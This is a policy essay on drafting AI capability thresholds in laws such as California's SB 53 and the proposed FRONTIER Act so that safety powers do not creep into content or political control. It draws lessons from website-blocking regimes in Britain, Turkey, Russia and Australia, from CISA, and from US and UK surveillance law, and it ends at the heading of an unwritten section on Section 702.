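# Designing AI capability thresholds that resist mission creep into content and political control

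## What capability thresholds are and how a safety mandate can outgrow its purpose

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which an AI model's developer must meet a legal duty or apply a safeguard it committed to beforehand. For example, if a model can give someone with an ordinary biology degree substantial help in making a known pathogen, its developer might be barred from releasing it until outside testers have checked its protections.

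Legislators in the United States have begun to write laws around such thresholds. California's took effect on 1 January 2026, and a bill in Congress would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. That power is worth having if the danger is real, but it also extends to some of the most widely used sources of information in the world, and whoever holds it in ten years may want to use it for something else. Drafters need to limit the power to measurable catastrophic harm, so that nobody can use it against speech or political opponents, while keeping it broad enough to cover that harm.

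### What sets off a duty

These laws apply to frontier models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, describes foundation models as general-purpose systems that take a great deal of data and computing power to build and can then serve many different applications. Frontier models are the most capable of these. Because the standard for "most capable" changes every few months and a statute needs a fact that a developer's lawyer can check, drafters use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation that stands in for capability. The usual threshold is 10^26 arithmetic operations, or FLOP. A developer can calculate a model's training computation before anyone has tested the model, but the figure doesn't show whether the model is dangerous. The report calls thresholds in general "often imperfect but necessary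 tools".

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is mainly a disclosure law. Its main requirements are that developers publish how they govern and reduce risk and report certain safety incidents (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). A developer's obligations depend on two thresholds, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of the bill. A developer that passes only the compute threshold must publish a high-level transparency report. One that also has more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a full framework for managing catastrophic risk, though the law lets the company decide what the framework contains.

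The federal bill goes further. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on 23 July 2026, and it went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, as LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records. It has three tiers, each carrying the duties of those below it, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes them as follows.

| Developer | Trigger | Main duties added |
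|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency report with each new frontier model; reports of critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Published risk framework; yearly independent audit; registration |
| Very large frontier | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending | Continuing assessment by a federally licensed independent evaluator |

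Capability comes in at the middle tier, where a large developer's framework must identify the risk thresholds the company uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk, roughly, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident of a listed kind. So compute and money determine which developers the scheme covers, and capability then governs what a covered developer may safely do with a given model. The bill lets developers choose the capability levels, subject to minimum requirements that a new Under Secretary of Commerce writes and must review at least once a year. The scheme can therefore change a good deal after Congress has voted on it. Some of that flexibility is unavoidable, since nobody can list in 2026 the tests that will matter in 2030.

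### Mission creep and legitimate extension

Mission creep is the growth of a mandate beyond the purpose that justified it, without a fresh and open decision to extend it. The closest thing to a theory of it comes from the study of surveillance and databases, where the common term is "function creep". Hundreds of publications a year used that term, but according to *The concept of function creep* (2021), by the Dutch technology regulation scholar Bert-Jaap Koops, nobody had ever written a paper on what it meant. Koops defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity".

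In that definition, the "proper activity" is what the system is for. A transformative change is a change in kind, so merely adding cameras to a camera network does not count. The change is imperceptible because each step looks like more of the same, and contestable because people would have had reason to argue about it if they had noticed. In the abstract for Tilburg University's *TILT seminar*, Koops adds that creep differs from ordinary innovation because those responsible have not sufficiently acknowledged that the change needs discussion.

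Koops was writing about data-processing systems, but the idea also applies to legal powers. It implies that extending a power is legitimate if the body that granted it openly decides on the new use, based on evidence about the new harm. SB 53 anticipates such an extension. In the text that the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, the legislature found that smaller developers' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Covering those developers through a new act, after hearings on what their models can do, would be a legitimate extension, whereas an agency that covered them by quietly redefining "frontier" would be engaging in mission creep, even if it were right about the danger.

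The test catches only growth in a mandate that nobody decided on. If a legislature reviewed many studies and then voted openly to police political speech, that would not be mission creep, though it might well be unconstitutional and would certainly be a bad law. The test therefore has to work alongside limits on what anyone may decide.

An essay from the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objects that definitions such as Koops's make creep look like an exception because they rest on a system's technical properties. It argues that repurposing is how algorithmic systems normally operate, and that the possibility of adding functions is one of their core features. This seems right about databases and at least partly right about regulators, since an office with skilled testers and access to every leading model could examine those models for almost anything. A drafter who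 accepts the point will expect pressure to widen the mandate, whoever holds office, and will not rely on good intentions to resist it.

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the law professor Eugene Volokh (2003) examines why mandates widen even when nobody plans it. He defines a slippery slope as any case in which decision A, which a person might favour, materially raises the chance that *other people* will bring about decision B, which that person opposes. By this reasoning, a clear line between testing a model for bioweapons knowledge and testing it for political slant offers little protection unless later legislators, judges and voters are likely to draw it in the same place.

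His most useful mechanism is about cost, and he illustrates it with street cameras. Suppose 20% of voters want no cameras, 20% want cameras without face recognition, and 60% want cameras with it, but 30% of each pro-camera group object to the expense. A proposal to install the full system at once gets 42% of the vote (70% of 60%) and fails. Plain cameras pass with 56%, because the moderates who want cameras without face recognition add 14%. A few years later the cameras are paid for, the objection to the expense is gone, and face recognition passes with 60%. Although nobody's principles have changed, the moderates' votes for plain cameras have led to the outcome they most opposed.

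An AI testing office could have the same effect as the cameras. Voters who would never fund a federal bureau to grade chatbots on their politics may not object when an existing office, with staff and legal access to the models, could add that test at little extra cost. Volokh suggests asking what information, tools, experience and legal power any measure gives the government, and what else each would make cheaper.

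He acknowledges the theory's limits. It is very hard to show that A caused B, since B might have happened anyway, so he argues mostly from hypotheticals. A modest measure can also have the opposite effect, rousing its opponents to block anything further. He concentrates on legislatures and courts, noting only that much of the analysis may also apply to administrative and executive decisions. This is a gap for AI thresholds, because the person most likely to stretch the mandate is an official.

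Volokh uses the term "slippery slope inefficiency" for cases where voters reject a policy that most people think is a good idea because enough swing voters fear it will lead to a second policy they oppose. Firm limits on the second policy can make the first easier to pass, so someone who wants a strong rule on biological weapons has a practical reason to want equally strong protection for speech in the same act.

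### Six expansion routes

A safety mandate can grow in at least six ways. The examples are invented.

1. New categories: a legislature adds "loss of public trust in institutions" to a list that had held only weapons, cyberattack and loss of control.
2. Looser reading: an agency decides that a chatbot explaining how strikers once closed a port is giving "assistance" with an attack on infrastructure.
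3. A lower trigger: a regulator cuts the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^24 operations, and rules meant for a handful of companies now reach a university's research model.
4. Reuse of information or powers: incident reports that developers filed for biosecurity reasons go to an office investigating whether their products favour one party.
5. Persistence after the emergency: officials keep renewing an order that suspended a model during a wave of cyberattacks, two years after engineers fixed the flaw.
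6. Pressure through other laws or informal threats: an official lets a developer know that its export licence may depend on how its chatbot talks about the president.

Some routes are more visible outside government than others. Adding a category to a statute takes a public vote, but a looser reading may need only an internal memo, and the conversation about the export licence may leave no document. Lower triggers and looser readings can also succeed because people aren't paying attention. On his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh describes how people who would have resisted a move from position 0 to position E may pay no attention to the smaller steps from 0 to A or from A to B.

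Trouble enforcing a rule can also lead to a stricter one. Volokh argues that some voters would prefer to have no law on a subject but, once there is one, cannot bear to see people flout it, so they support harsher enforcement. If developers designed training runs to stop just short of 10^26 operations, people would demand a lower threshold, including some who had opposed having one.

Lowering a threshold or adding a new category can still be justified. For example, a legislature passes the test above if it lowers a compute threshold because testers found weapons-relevant ability in a small model.

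A safety mandate can also be broad from the start. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, another bill in Congress, uses the same trigger of 10^26 operations. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, it would have the Department of Energy test models for the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", a term that covers loss of control and threats to critical infrastructure but also serious erosions of civil liberties and competition. If Congress passed the bill, it would be choosing that breadth openly, but officials could later stretch it. People on both sides of nearly every dispute over online speech say they are defending civil liberties, so an official who wanted to regulate a chatbot's political answers would only need to interpret that category broadly.

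### The widening of "safety"

Much of the pressure on these categories comes from the word "safety", whose meaning has expanded. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, borrow a framework from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who observed that concepts of harm tend to broaden over time. They broaden vertically when they take in milder cases, and horizontally when they take in new kinds of case. Haslam's example is bullying, which researchers in the 1970s defined as intentional, repeated aggression by a stronger child against a weaker one. The term came to include unrepeated and unintentional acts (vertical), and then the conduct of adults in offices and of people online (horizontal).

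To show that the meaning of "safety" has shifted in the same way, Fearnley and Habli start with the definition used in safety science, the engineering discipline behind standards for industrial electronics and cars. Under that definition, a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment, where harm to health mostly means bodily injury and severe psychological damage. They then compare recent statements about AI with this definition. Their examples of horizontal creep include the UK's AI Safety Institute, which listed bias, persuasion and influence on democracy among safety-relevant matters, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that asked the government to adopt an "expansive" definition. For vertical creep, they cite proposed safety benchmarks that cover offensive language or users' emotional wellbeing, and the EU AI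 Act's ban on certain manipulative systems that cause psychological harm.

This evidence is more suggestive than conclusive. The quotations prove that broad uses exist in influential places, but they don't measure how common those uses are or when they became dominant. The baseline also comes from a neighbouring discipline, not from an earlier stage of AI research. Fearnley and Habli have established that the two ways of talking differ, but it is less certain whether one grew out of the other.

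Fearnley and Habli also do not call the widening a mistake, and there are good reasons to follow them. AI systems can do harm that a braking system or a reactor control could not, such as drawing a vulnerable person into months of manipulative conversation, and a concept of safety that ignored such harm would be out of date. A wider concept also obliges developers to state which harms they mean when they call a product safe. The biggest problem with rolling the concept back is that Fearnley and Habli class existential risk, including the loss of human control over AI, as horizontal creep too. A drafter who treated every departure from the engineering baseline as an error would have to exclude one of the main dangers that frontier laws exist to address.

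Defining safety broadly still causes problems. Fearnley and Habli quote the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained that the declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". Such breadth leads to quarrels over funding and territory in a research field, but in a statute it expands legal authority. If an act lets an official restrict "unsafe" models without defining the word, the official can choose from its whole range of meanings.

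Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, proposes a narrower criterion in The Regulatory Review's *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps*. He argues that new AI rules should address "threshold-crossing capabilities", which let people do harm that was previously impossible or impractical. He includes bioweapon design and autonomous cyberattack but excludes deepfakes, bias and misinformation, because they intensify old problems that existing law can handle with modest changes. The criterion is attractive, but Frazier's own discussion shows how it can be stretched. He argues that AI's power to infer private facts nobody disclosed is also new in kind, though he concedes that reasonable people might disagree. An advocate could say the same of personalised political persuasion. Novelty is a sensible reason to include a harm in a safety mandate, but the mandate should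 still list the harms it covers.

### A mandate too loose or too tight

Fearnley and Habli warn against both a definition so broad that it becomes meaningless in practice and one so narrow that it misses serious harm. Both dangers become concrete when the law includes a power to block a model. A cabinet secretary with authority over "threats to public safety" could block a chatbot whose answers embarrass the government a month before an election. The secretary would not need to win in court, because a five-week delay would last past the vote.

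A narrow mandate can fail less noticeably, by missing developers it should cover. Frazier cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which built an advanced model for less than the leading American laboratories spend, as a sign that more developers can now reach the frontier. Their models may fall below a threshold set in computation or dollars. Bommasani and colleagues therefore advise lawmakers to provide ways to adapt thresholds over time and to replace the metric if it stops working.

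A rule that guards against mission creep can also let dangerous models escape regulation. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary may raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it, so only Congress can widen the law's reach. But training methods keep getting more efficient. If they bring weapons-relevant ability to models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, those models will fall outside the bill's emergency power, and the office best placed to notice can only ask Congress for an amendment.

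## What a drafter can learn from online content regulation

A law that lets an official block an AI model closely resembles the laws that let officials block websites. Some of those laws are ten or twenty years old, so we can see what became of the limits their drafters wrote. Schemes in Britain, Turkey, Russia and Australia began with the protection of children or a short list of crimes and later covered much more. An American agency that protected voting machines ended up passing on complaints about social media posts. Because all five mandates grew, they show how mandates can expand but not how often they do, and some other mandates have stayed narrow. China's content rules for AI are less useful as a warning because political control was one of their aims from the start.

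### Britain: a filter with other uses

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity funded by the internet industry, keeps a list of web addresses where its analysts have found images of child sexual abuse. In 2004 BT, the country's largest internet provider, built a filter called Cleanfeed to stop its customers from reaching those addresses, though no statute required it to. Cleanfeed lets most requests through and diverts only those going to a server that hosts a listed page. A second machine compares the full address of each diverted request with the list and refuses only the matches, so BT can block one page without blocking the rest of the site.

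In December 2008 the Internet Watch Foundation added to its blocklist a Wikipedia article that showed a 1970s album cover with a naked girl on it. Internet providers' filters also stopped many British users from editing Wikipedia. The foundation removed the article from its list after several days of public complaint, but a less famous site might have waited much longer.

Film studios then found another use for the filter. They had won a judgment against Newzbin, a site for finding pirated films, but it reappeared offshore under a new name, so they asked the High Court to make BT block it. Section 97A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 lets the court issue an injunction against a service provider that knows somebody is using its service to infringe copyright. In July 2011, the studios won the first such order against an internet provider (Meale, 2011, *NewzBin2*).

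BT objected that the order would require general monitoring of its customers, and that it would breach the right to free expression because the law did not clearly provide for it. The European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body that follows media law, reports that the court rejected both arguments. BT's own filter weakened its position. A case summary of *Twentieth Century Fox Film Corp and Others v British Telecommunications Plc* notes that BT had proclaimed its ability to prevent other abuse of its systems and could not now deny it. According to SCL's *Online Copyright Infringement* (2011), the judge ordered BT to use blocking technology against Newzbin. Volokh's example of street cameras fits this case well because BT had already paid for the filter, so using it for a second purpose cost little.

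Website blocking orders spread from copyright to trade marks without new legislation. In 2014 Cartier and other luxury brands wanted internet providers to block sites selling counterfeits, but section 97A covers only copyright. The brands relied instead on the court's general power to grant injunctions, as 5RB's *Supreme Court win for ISPs in web-blocking costs case* (2018) explains. NIPC Law's *Injunctions against ISPs* (2018) traces that power to section 37(1) of the Senior Courts Act, which doesn't mention websites. The judge accepted the argument, and Bird & Bird's *Supreme Court rules costs of website blocking orders do not have to be borne by providers* describes the case as the first to confirm blocking orders for trade marks.

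In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the brands must reimburse providers for the cost of carrying out the blocks, according to UKSC Blog's *Cartier International AG & Ors v British Telecommunications Plc & Anor* (2018). This is a check on the system's use, because claimants who pay for each block have a reason to be selective. They must also persuade a judge each time. The British case shows how easily a blocking system can change purpose, but it is not evidence that such systems end in political censorship.

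### Turkey: a closed list with elastic words

When it was enacted in May 2007, Turkey's Law 5651 let courts and officials block online material only on suspicion of an offence on a closed list. The government said the law would combat the promotion of drugs, incitement to suicide, sexual exploitation and gambling, according to the *Opinion on Law No. 5651 on Regulation of Publications on the Internet* (2016) by the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law. But the list also included obscenity, which is hard to define, and political offences against the memory of Atatürk, the founder of the republic.

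The Atatürk offence led to the best-known case. In June 2009 a criminal court in Denizli ordered a block on one website hosted by Google Sites. The next day the telecoms directorate, TİB, told the court that it could block that site only by blocking all of Google Sites, and the court agreed. Ahmet Yıldırım, who published his academic work on Google Sites, could no longer reach his pages. Nearly three years later he still couldn't, although by his account prosecutors had dropped the original case because they could not identify the accused.

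In *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey had violated the right to free expression. Law 5651 did not authorise blocking an entire domain. However, it let TİB, the Turkish telecommunications directorate, request a wider block than the original order, and it did not require judges to consider whether a narrower one would work. The Denizli court had simply relied on TİB's recommendation.

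Officials also stretched the listed offences. The Venice Commission learned that judges and TİB were treating gay rights and dating sites as "obscenity" or "prostitution", although Turkey's criminal courts did not regard expressions of sexual orientation as obscene. In 2013 an Istanbul court blocked the dating site Grindr after a complaint about one fake account.

In March 2015 Turkey's parliament added Article 8/A to Law No. 5651, allowing urgent blocks to protect national security, public order or public health, or to prevent crime. These grounds could cover almost any political subject. The prime minister's office, and later the president's, could ask the telecoms regulator for a block, providers had four hours to carry it out, and a judge reviewed it afterwards. The Freedom of Expression Association's *Sanctions under Article 8/A of Law No. 5651* describes how the government used the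 article to block all of Wikipedia in 2017, for more than two and a half years. After police detained Istanbul's mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu, in March 2025, judges used it against student groups, opposition campaigns and maps of protests. They blocked 995 accounts on X that year, up from 20 in 2024.

That chapter is from *Digital Lockdown* (Akdeniz and Güven, 2026), part of a yearly survey by a Turkish campaign group. Turkey publishes no official totals (*Introduction*), so the survey is the main source of figures. It counts 40 newly blocked websites in 2007, 38,855 in 2014 and 314,843 in 2024, with a total of 1,505,484 by the end of 2025 (*Conclusion and General Assessment*).

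These totals exaggerate the mission creep. The survey's chapter on *Domain Names, URLs, News Articles and Content Blocked from Access in 2025* estimates that about 70% of the sites the telecoms regulator blocked that year were for gambling, which was on the list in 2007. (The introduction's lower count gives about 62%.) The figures for Article 8/A are much smaller but are better evidence of political use. Its 1,786 decisions between 2015 and 2025 affected 33,836 addresses, including more than 3,000 news articles.

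Turkey's Constitutional Court ended a ban on Twitter in April 2014, and in 2018 it annulled the regulator's power to block foreign sites for obscenity without a judge's approval. But by the end of 2019 the regulator was again blocking such sites without a judge's approval, according to the Freedom of Expression Association, and in October 2022 parliament restored the power and extended it to domestic sites. The court also annulled Article 9, which politicians had used to remove unflattering news by claiming it violated their personal rights, but they turned to Article 8/A, the national-security provision. The number of bodies that can order or request a block has grown to more than thirty, and *The Authority to Block Access in Türkiye* lists the Jockey Club among them.

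In October 2022 Turkey's parliament made it a crime to spread false information about security, public order or public health in order to create fear. The penalty is one to three years in prison, according to Amnesty International's *Turkey* (2022). The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly had asked Turkey not to pass the measure, citing the Venice Commission's *Urgent Joint Opinion on the Draft Amendments to the Penal Code* (2022). The law's supporters gave assurances that it would not affect journalists, but Bianet's *Disinformation law used against 83 journalists since 2022* shows that it did. The legal aid group MLSA cites parliamentary records showing that 4,590 people were investigated under it in the first two years.

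### Russia: from child protection to protest in 17 months

In July 2012 Russia created a register of websites carrying child pornography, information about drugs or methods of suicide. According to WILMap's *Federal Law No. 139-FZ (“Blacklist law”)*, the regulator, Roskomnadzor, notifies the site's owner and its host. If the material is still there after three days, the site goes on the register and every provider must block it. The government presented the law as child protection, but The Moscow Times' *Internet Law Takes Effect* (2012) reported that it also covered anything "illegal under Russian law".

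In December 2013 parliament created a similar procedure for calls to riot, extremist activities and unauthorised gatherings. This time the Prosecutor General could send a request straight to Roskomnadzor, without a court order. The lower house held the bill's first reading on 17 December and the other two on 20 December, according to Agentura.ru's *Circling the Lion's Den*.

Within three months the Prosecutor General had used the new power against three opposition news sites, one of them founded by the former chess champion Garry Kasparov. The request, which appears in the European Court of Human Rights' *OOO Flavus and Others v. Russia* (2020), cited "a uniform thematic trend" in the sites' coverage of unlawful protests, and one of the articles it listed was a report on the arrest of demonstrators. The law required Roskomnadzor's notices to give the address of the offending page, but they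 named whole sites, so the owners did not know what to remove. The owner of Kasparov's site guessed that a picture was the problem, replaced it and asked Roskomnadzor to restore access, but received no reply.

Russian courts upheld the blocks. The European Court found that they violated free expression, but only in June 2020, more than six years after the blocks began. In a related case, Roskomnadzor's block on one site also cut off a lawful site that shared its IP address. Groups intervening in the case said the same had happened to millions of other lawful sites, according to ECHRCaseLaw's *Arbitrary blocking of websites. A blatant violation of the freedom of expression*.

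### Australia: growth by public vote

Australia's online safety regulator has also grown a great deal, mostly through legislation that named each new purpose. The Enhancing Online Safety for Children Act 2015 created a Children's eSafety Commissioner, who could have social media companies remove material that bullied a particular child. In 2017 parliament dropped "Children's" from the title and extended the office's work to all Australians. It added intimate images shared without consent in 2018 and "abhorrent violent material" in 2019, after a gunman livestreamed his attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. The Online Safety Act 2021 added serious abuse of adults and a power to have internet providers block violent material. Since December 2025, a 2024 amendment has required platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent children under 16 from having accounts.

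Parliament made a fresh and open decision each time, so most of this was not mission creep. People who oppose the under-16 rule can see who voted for it. Open legislation also gives opponents a chance to win. In November 2024 the government dropped an online misinformation bill, which would have given powers to a different regulator, because it lacked the votes in the Senate.

Separate definitions also help. The scheme for adults covers only material that seems likely to have been intended to cause serious harm to a particular person, which is a higher bar than the scheme for children sets. In 2024 the commissioner ordered X to remove a Canadian campaigner's post attacking a transgender man in Australia, but the Administrative Review Tribunal set the order aside in July 2025 because the post did not meet the adult definition.

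Turkey and Russia also changed their laws by public vote, so a vote alone does not make a decision meaningfully open. The Venice Commission's opinion cites a complaint that Turkey's 2014 amendments were introduced without consultation, in a bill that also covered family policy and health insurance. Australia is an imperfect contrast because its parliament passed the under-16 law in little more than a week. The important differences are that Australians could see what each bill was for and that the regulator complied when it lost.

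### The United States: growth without a vote

In the American case, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had no power to block content. CISA helps protect critical infrastructure, such as power grids, from attack. In January 2017, the year before Congress created the agency in its present form, the Secretary of Homeland Security designated election infrastructure, such as voting machines and voter databases, as critical without a vote in Congress. State and local officials later began alerting CISA to false posts about how and when to vote. Around the 2020 election, CISA's staff forwarded these posts to social media companies, which decided under their own rules whether to remove them. In January 2021, the agency turned its foreign influence team into one that dealt with false information generally, including from Americans.

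Each step had a rationale, since a post giving the wrong closing time for the polls can stop someone from voting as surely as a broken machine can. But CISA had moved from protecting machines to policing beliefs about elections, and only the executive branch had decided that it should. The word "infrastructure" did little to limit this expansion. Jen Easterly, then the agency's director, said in 2021 that the most critical infrastructure was "our cognitive infrastructure", a phrase broad enough to cover anything a person might think.

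Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued officials across the federal government, including at CISA, for pressing platforms to suppress posts about Covid-19 and elections. Lower courts granted injunctions, but the Supreme Court reversed them by six votes to three in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) because the plaintiffs lacked standing, the personal stake required to sue. They had not adequately linked the restrictions on their posts to particular officials, since platforms also had their own reasons to act, or shown that the same harm was likely to recur. The court did not decide whether any official, at CISA or elsewhere, had violated the First Amendment.

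CISA had stopped forwarding posts before the 2022 elections. In January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against "federal censorship", and within weeks the agency had put staff who had worked on false information on leave and paused its election security work for a review. It also cut funding for a network through which states shared warnings of cyberattacks on elections. The executive branch had both started and ended the work on speech without a vote, and the work on voting machines suffered too.

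### Clauses these cases support

Cleanfeed is a reason to restrict the testing office as well as the trigger. The act should forbid the office to use its tests, staff and access for anything but the listed risks. Because of Cartier, the act should also state that no general power of a court or agency can authorise a block that the act itself does not.

Turkey's experience shows that a closed list of harms constrains officials only as far as its terms are precise. Each harm needs a definition that courts already apply strictly or that testers can measure. The list should have no residual ground such as "public order", because officials who lose one ground will move to another. A block should also restrict no more than the danger requires. This is harder with a model than with a website, where an official can block one page and leave the rest. Withdrawing a model removes its help with history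 homework along with its knowledge of viruses, so every such order resembles the one against Google Sites. The act should therefore require officials to show that a narrower measure, such as repairing a safeguard or disabling one function, would not be enough.

The Russian notices did not tell owners what they had done wrong. An order against a model should name the listed risk, the test result that demonstrates it and the change that would get the order lifted. An official who can't name all three is probably objecting to something other than a listed risk.

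Australia's experience suggests that drafters shouldn't try to prevent all expansion of a regulatory scheme. A legislature can't stop its successors from passing new laws, and sometimes they will be right to pass them. But a drafter can give each regulated category its own definition and right of appeal, so that powers parliament granted for one danger don't automatically apply to a category added later for another.

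The best protection against informal pressure of the kind alleged in *Murthy* is probably a public log. The act could require officials to record every request they make to a developer about what its model may say, and to publish the log after a short delay. Congress cannot waive the constitutional requirement of standing, but a log would supply some of the evidence that the *Murthy* plaintiffs lacked. People who care mainly about catastrophic risk also have reason to support a log, because an AI safety office that drifts into regulating speech could lose its work on biological weapons in the backlash, as CISA lost much of its work on election security.

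## What a drafter can learn from surveillance law

People notice when a website stops loading but rarely learn that an official has looked at their phone records, so a surveillance mandate can grow for years before anyone outside government objects. American and British legislatures have tried several kinds of limit on surveillance powers, and official counts and court rulings give some idea of which made a difference. An AI safety office would raise similar problems because it would have to keep some work secret, such as the details of weapons tests.

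### How "relevant" came to cover everyone

Before the USA PATRIOT Act, the FBI could demand business records in intelligence investigations only from transport carriers, hotels, storage facilities and vehicle rental firms, and it needed specific facts suggesting that the person concerned was a foreign power or its agent (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities*, 2026). Congress passed the Act within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Section 215 removed both restrictions and let the FBI ask for "any tangible thing". To limit this power, Congress added a requirement in March 2006 that the records be "relevant" to an authorised investigation.

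Two months later the same word became the legal basis for collecting most Americans' phone records. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears the government's surveillance applications in secret, began ordering telephone companies to give their records to the National Security Agency (NSA) every day. The records showed which numbers had called each other, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. According to Midpage's *American Civil Liberties Union v. Clapper* (2015), analysts entered a known number as a "seed", found the numbers in contact with it, and then searched for the contacts of those numbers in further "hops".

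The government reasoned that analysts could find unknown suspects only by tracing contacts through a complete set of call records, so the whole set was relevant even though nearly all the calls in it were innocent. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, objected that this reasoning made "essentially the entire nation's calling records" (as quoted by the news site Rappler) relevant to every counterterrorism investigation. The reasoning has no natural stopping point, because an analyst could make the same case for everyone's bank records.

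barnoldlaw's *PCLOB on NSA metadata collection* (2014) notes that the surveillance court renewed the programme about every ninety days. More than a dozen judges approved it over seven years, but the court did not write a full opinion explaining why the statute allowed it until August 2013, after Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked one of the orders to the press. Congress renewed section 215 in 2010 and 2011 while this interpretation of it was secret. Members could in principle read a classified summary, but in 2011 the House Intelligence Committee did not pass it on to other representatives, and some of them voted to renew the section without knowing how the government was using it.

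The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board might have objected earlier, but it had no members for more than four years. According to its *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014), Congress made the board independent in 2007, which ended the existing members' terms in January 2008. The Senate confirmed no replacements until August 2012, and the chairman took office only days before the first stories about Snowden's documents.

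Once the board had members, its majority concluded in January 2014 that the programme lacked a "viable legal foundation" and had shown "only limited value". It could not identify one case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. According to Hunton, a law firm, part of the legal objection was that Congress had designed section 215 to let the FBI obtain records relevant to an investigation, and the NSA's collection went far beyond that. Techdirt (2014) points out that the board nevertheless believed officials had acted in good faith. Officials can therefore interpret a vague word such as "relevant" very broadly without intending to abuse it.

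The board could only recommend ending the programme, and a year later EFF, a digital rights group, reported that the government had not done so. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled in *ACLU v. Clapper* that section 215 had never authorised the programme. According to the court, as quoted by the law firm Steptoe, the government argued that irrelevant records counted as relevant because they might help the NSA "at some unknown time in the future". The court also rejected the argument that Congress had approved this interpretation by renewing the section, because the public and many members of Congress had never seen that interpretation.

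The ruling did not stop the collection by itself. The judges did not order an injunction or decide whether the programme was constitutional (Justia, *ACLU v. Clapper*, 2015). Judge Sack noted in a separate opinion that Congress could in effect overrule the decision by changing the statute (*ACLU, et al. v. Clapper, et al*). But section 215 was due to expire on 1 June 2015, less than four weeks after the ruling, and members of Congress who opposed bulk collection could refuse to renew it unchanged. The USA FREEDOM Act, which became law on 2 June, banned bulk collection and required each order to name a "specific selection term", such as a phone number. In a later opinion, the appeals court said that Congress had "endorsed our understanding" of relevance (quoted in emptywheel, 2015).

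Congress let section 215 expire on 15 March 2020, but the government can still use it for investigations that began before that date and for offences that began or occurred before it. According to ODNI, the surveillance court issued 17 orders for business records between 2023 and 2025, all under the expired version. The government collected about 268,000 identifiers, such as phone numbers and email addresses, under the three orders from 2025.

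### Delayed notice of searches

Section 213 of the PATRIOT Act lets a judge authorise investigators to search a place and tell the owner afterwards. The government argued for it after September 11 as a way to catch terrorists without alerting them, but its wording covers any federal crime. In fiscal 2013, 51 of 11,129 requests concerned terrorism, and most of the rest concerned drugs. In fiscal 2023, federal courts received 16,987 requests for new warrants and 9,328 requests to extend existing ones. They denied 73 of the requests for new warrants, according to U.S. Courts' *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report 2023*.

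Terrorism was the main justification in the speeches, but Congress left it out of the operative clause, so officials did not have to stretch the law to use delayed-notice searches in drug cases. The Justice Department can fairly reply that courts allowed delayed notice before 2001, and that a drug dealer who learns of a search is as likely to destroy evidence as a terrorist is. If a sponsor talks about engineered pandemics but the bill says "serious harm", the law will cover serious harm of any kind.

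Use of these warrants kept growing even though two popular safeguards were in place throughout. A judge had to approve every warrant, and since fiscal 2007 the courts have had to report the totals to Congress each year. The statute, which Justia reproduces, also requires judges to report the offence in each case. Judges can refuse only requests that fail the legal standard, which does not require the crime to be serious enough to justify a secret search.

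### British councils and petty offences

Britain's Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 shows what happens when a legislature adds a minimum level of seriousness only later. The act regulated covert surveillance by police and intelligence agencies, but it also let local councils watch people secretly to detect crime or to prevent crime or disorder. A council officer could authorize the surveillance without outside approval. Because the act initially set no minimum level of seriousness for the crime, councils used the power against people suspected of dropping litter or letting their dogs foul the pavement.

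The best-known case began in early 2008, when Poole Borough Council suspected a family of lying about their address to get a child into a popular school. Council staff followed Jenny Paton, her partner and their three children for about three weeks. The family did live in the school's catchment area. In August 2010 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, ruled the operation unlawful.

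Since 1 November 2012, the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 has required a magistrate to approve a council's covert surveillance before it begins. A ministerial order that took effect the same day restricts such surveillance to offences with a maximum sentence of at least six months in prison, and to the sale of alcohol or tobacco to children. Littering and dog fouling carry only fines, so councils can no longer use the power against them.

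Councils' use of covert surveillance fell after the change, but it had already been falling, so the drop does not prove that the new rules caused it. The Poole case had embarrassed councils, and in 2008 their own national association told them to stop using the power for trivial offences. Unlike publicity, the seriousness floor made petty cases unlawful, and they stayed unlawful after newspapers lost interest. It also gave the magistrate a simple question to ask about each application.

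### Section 702 and searches for Americans

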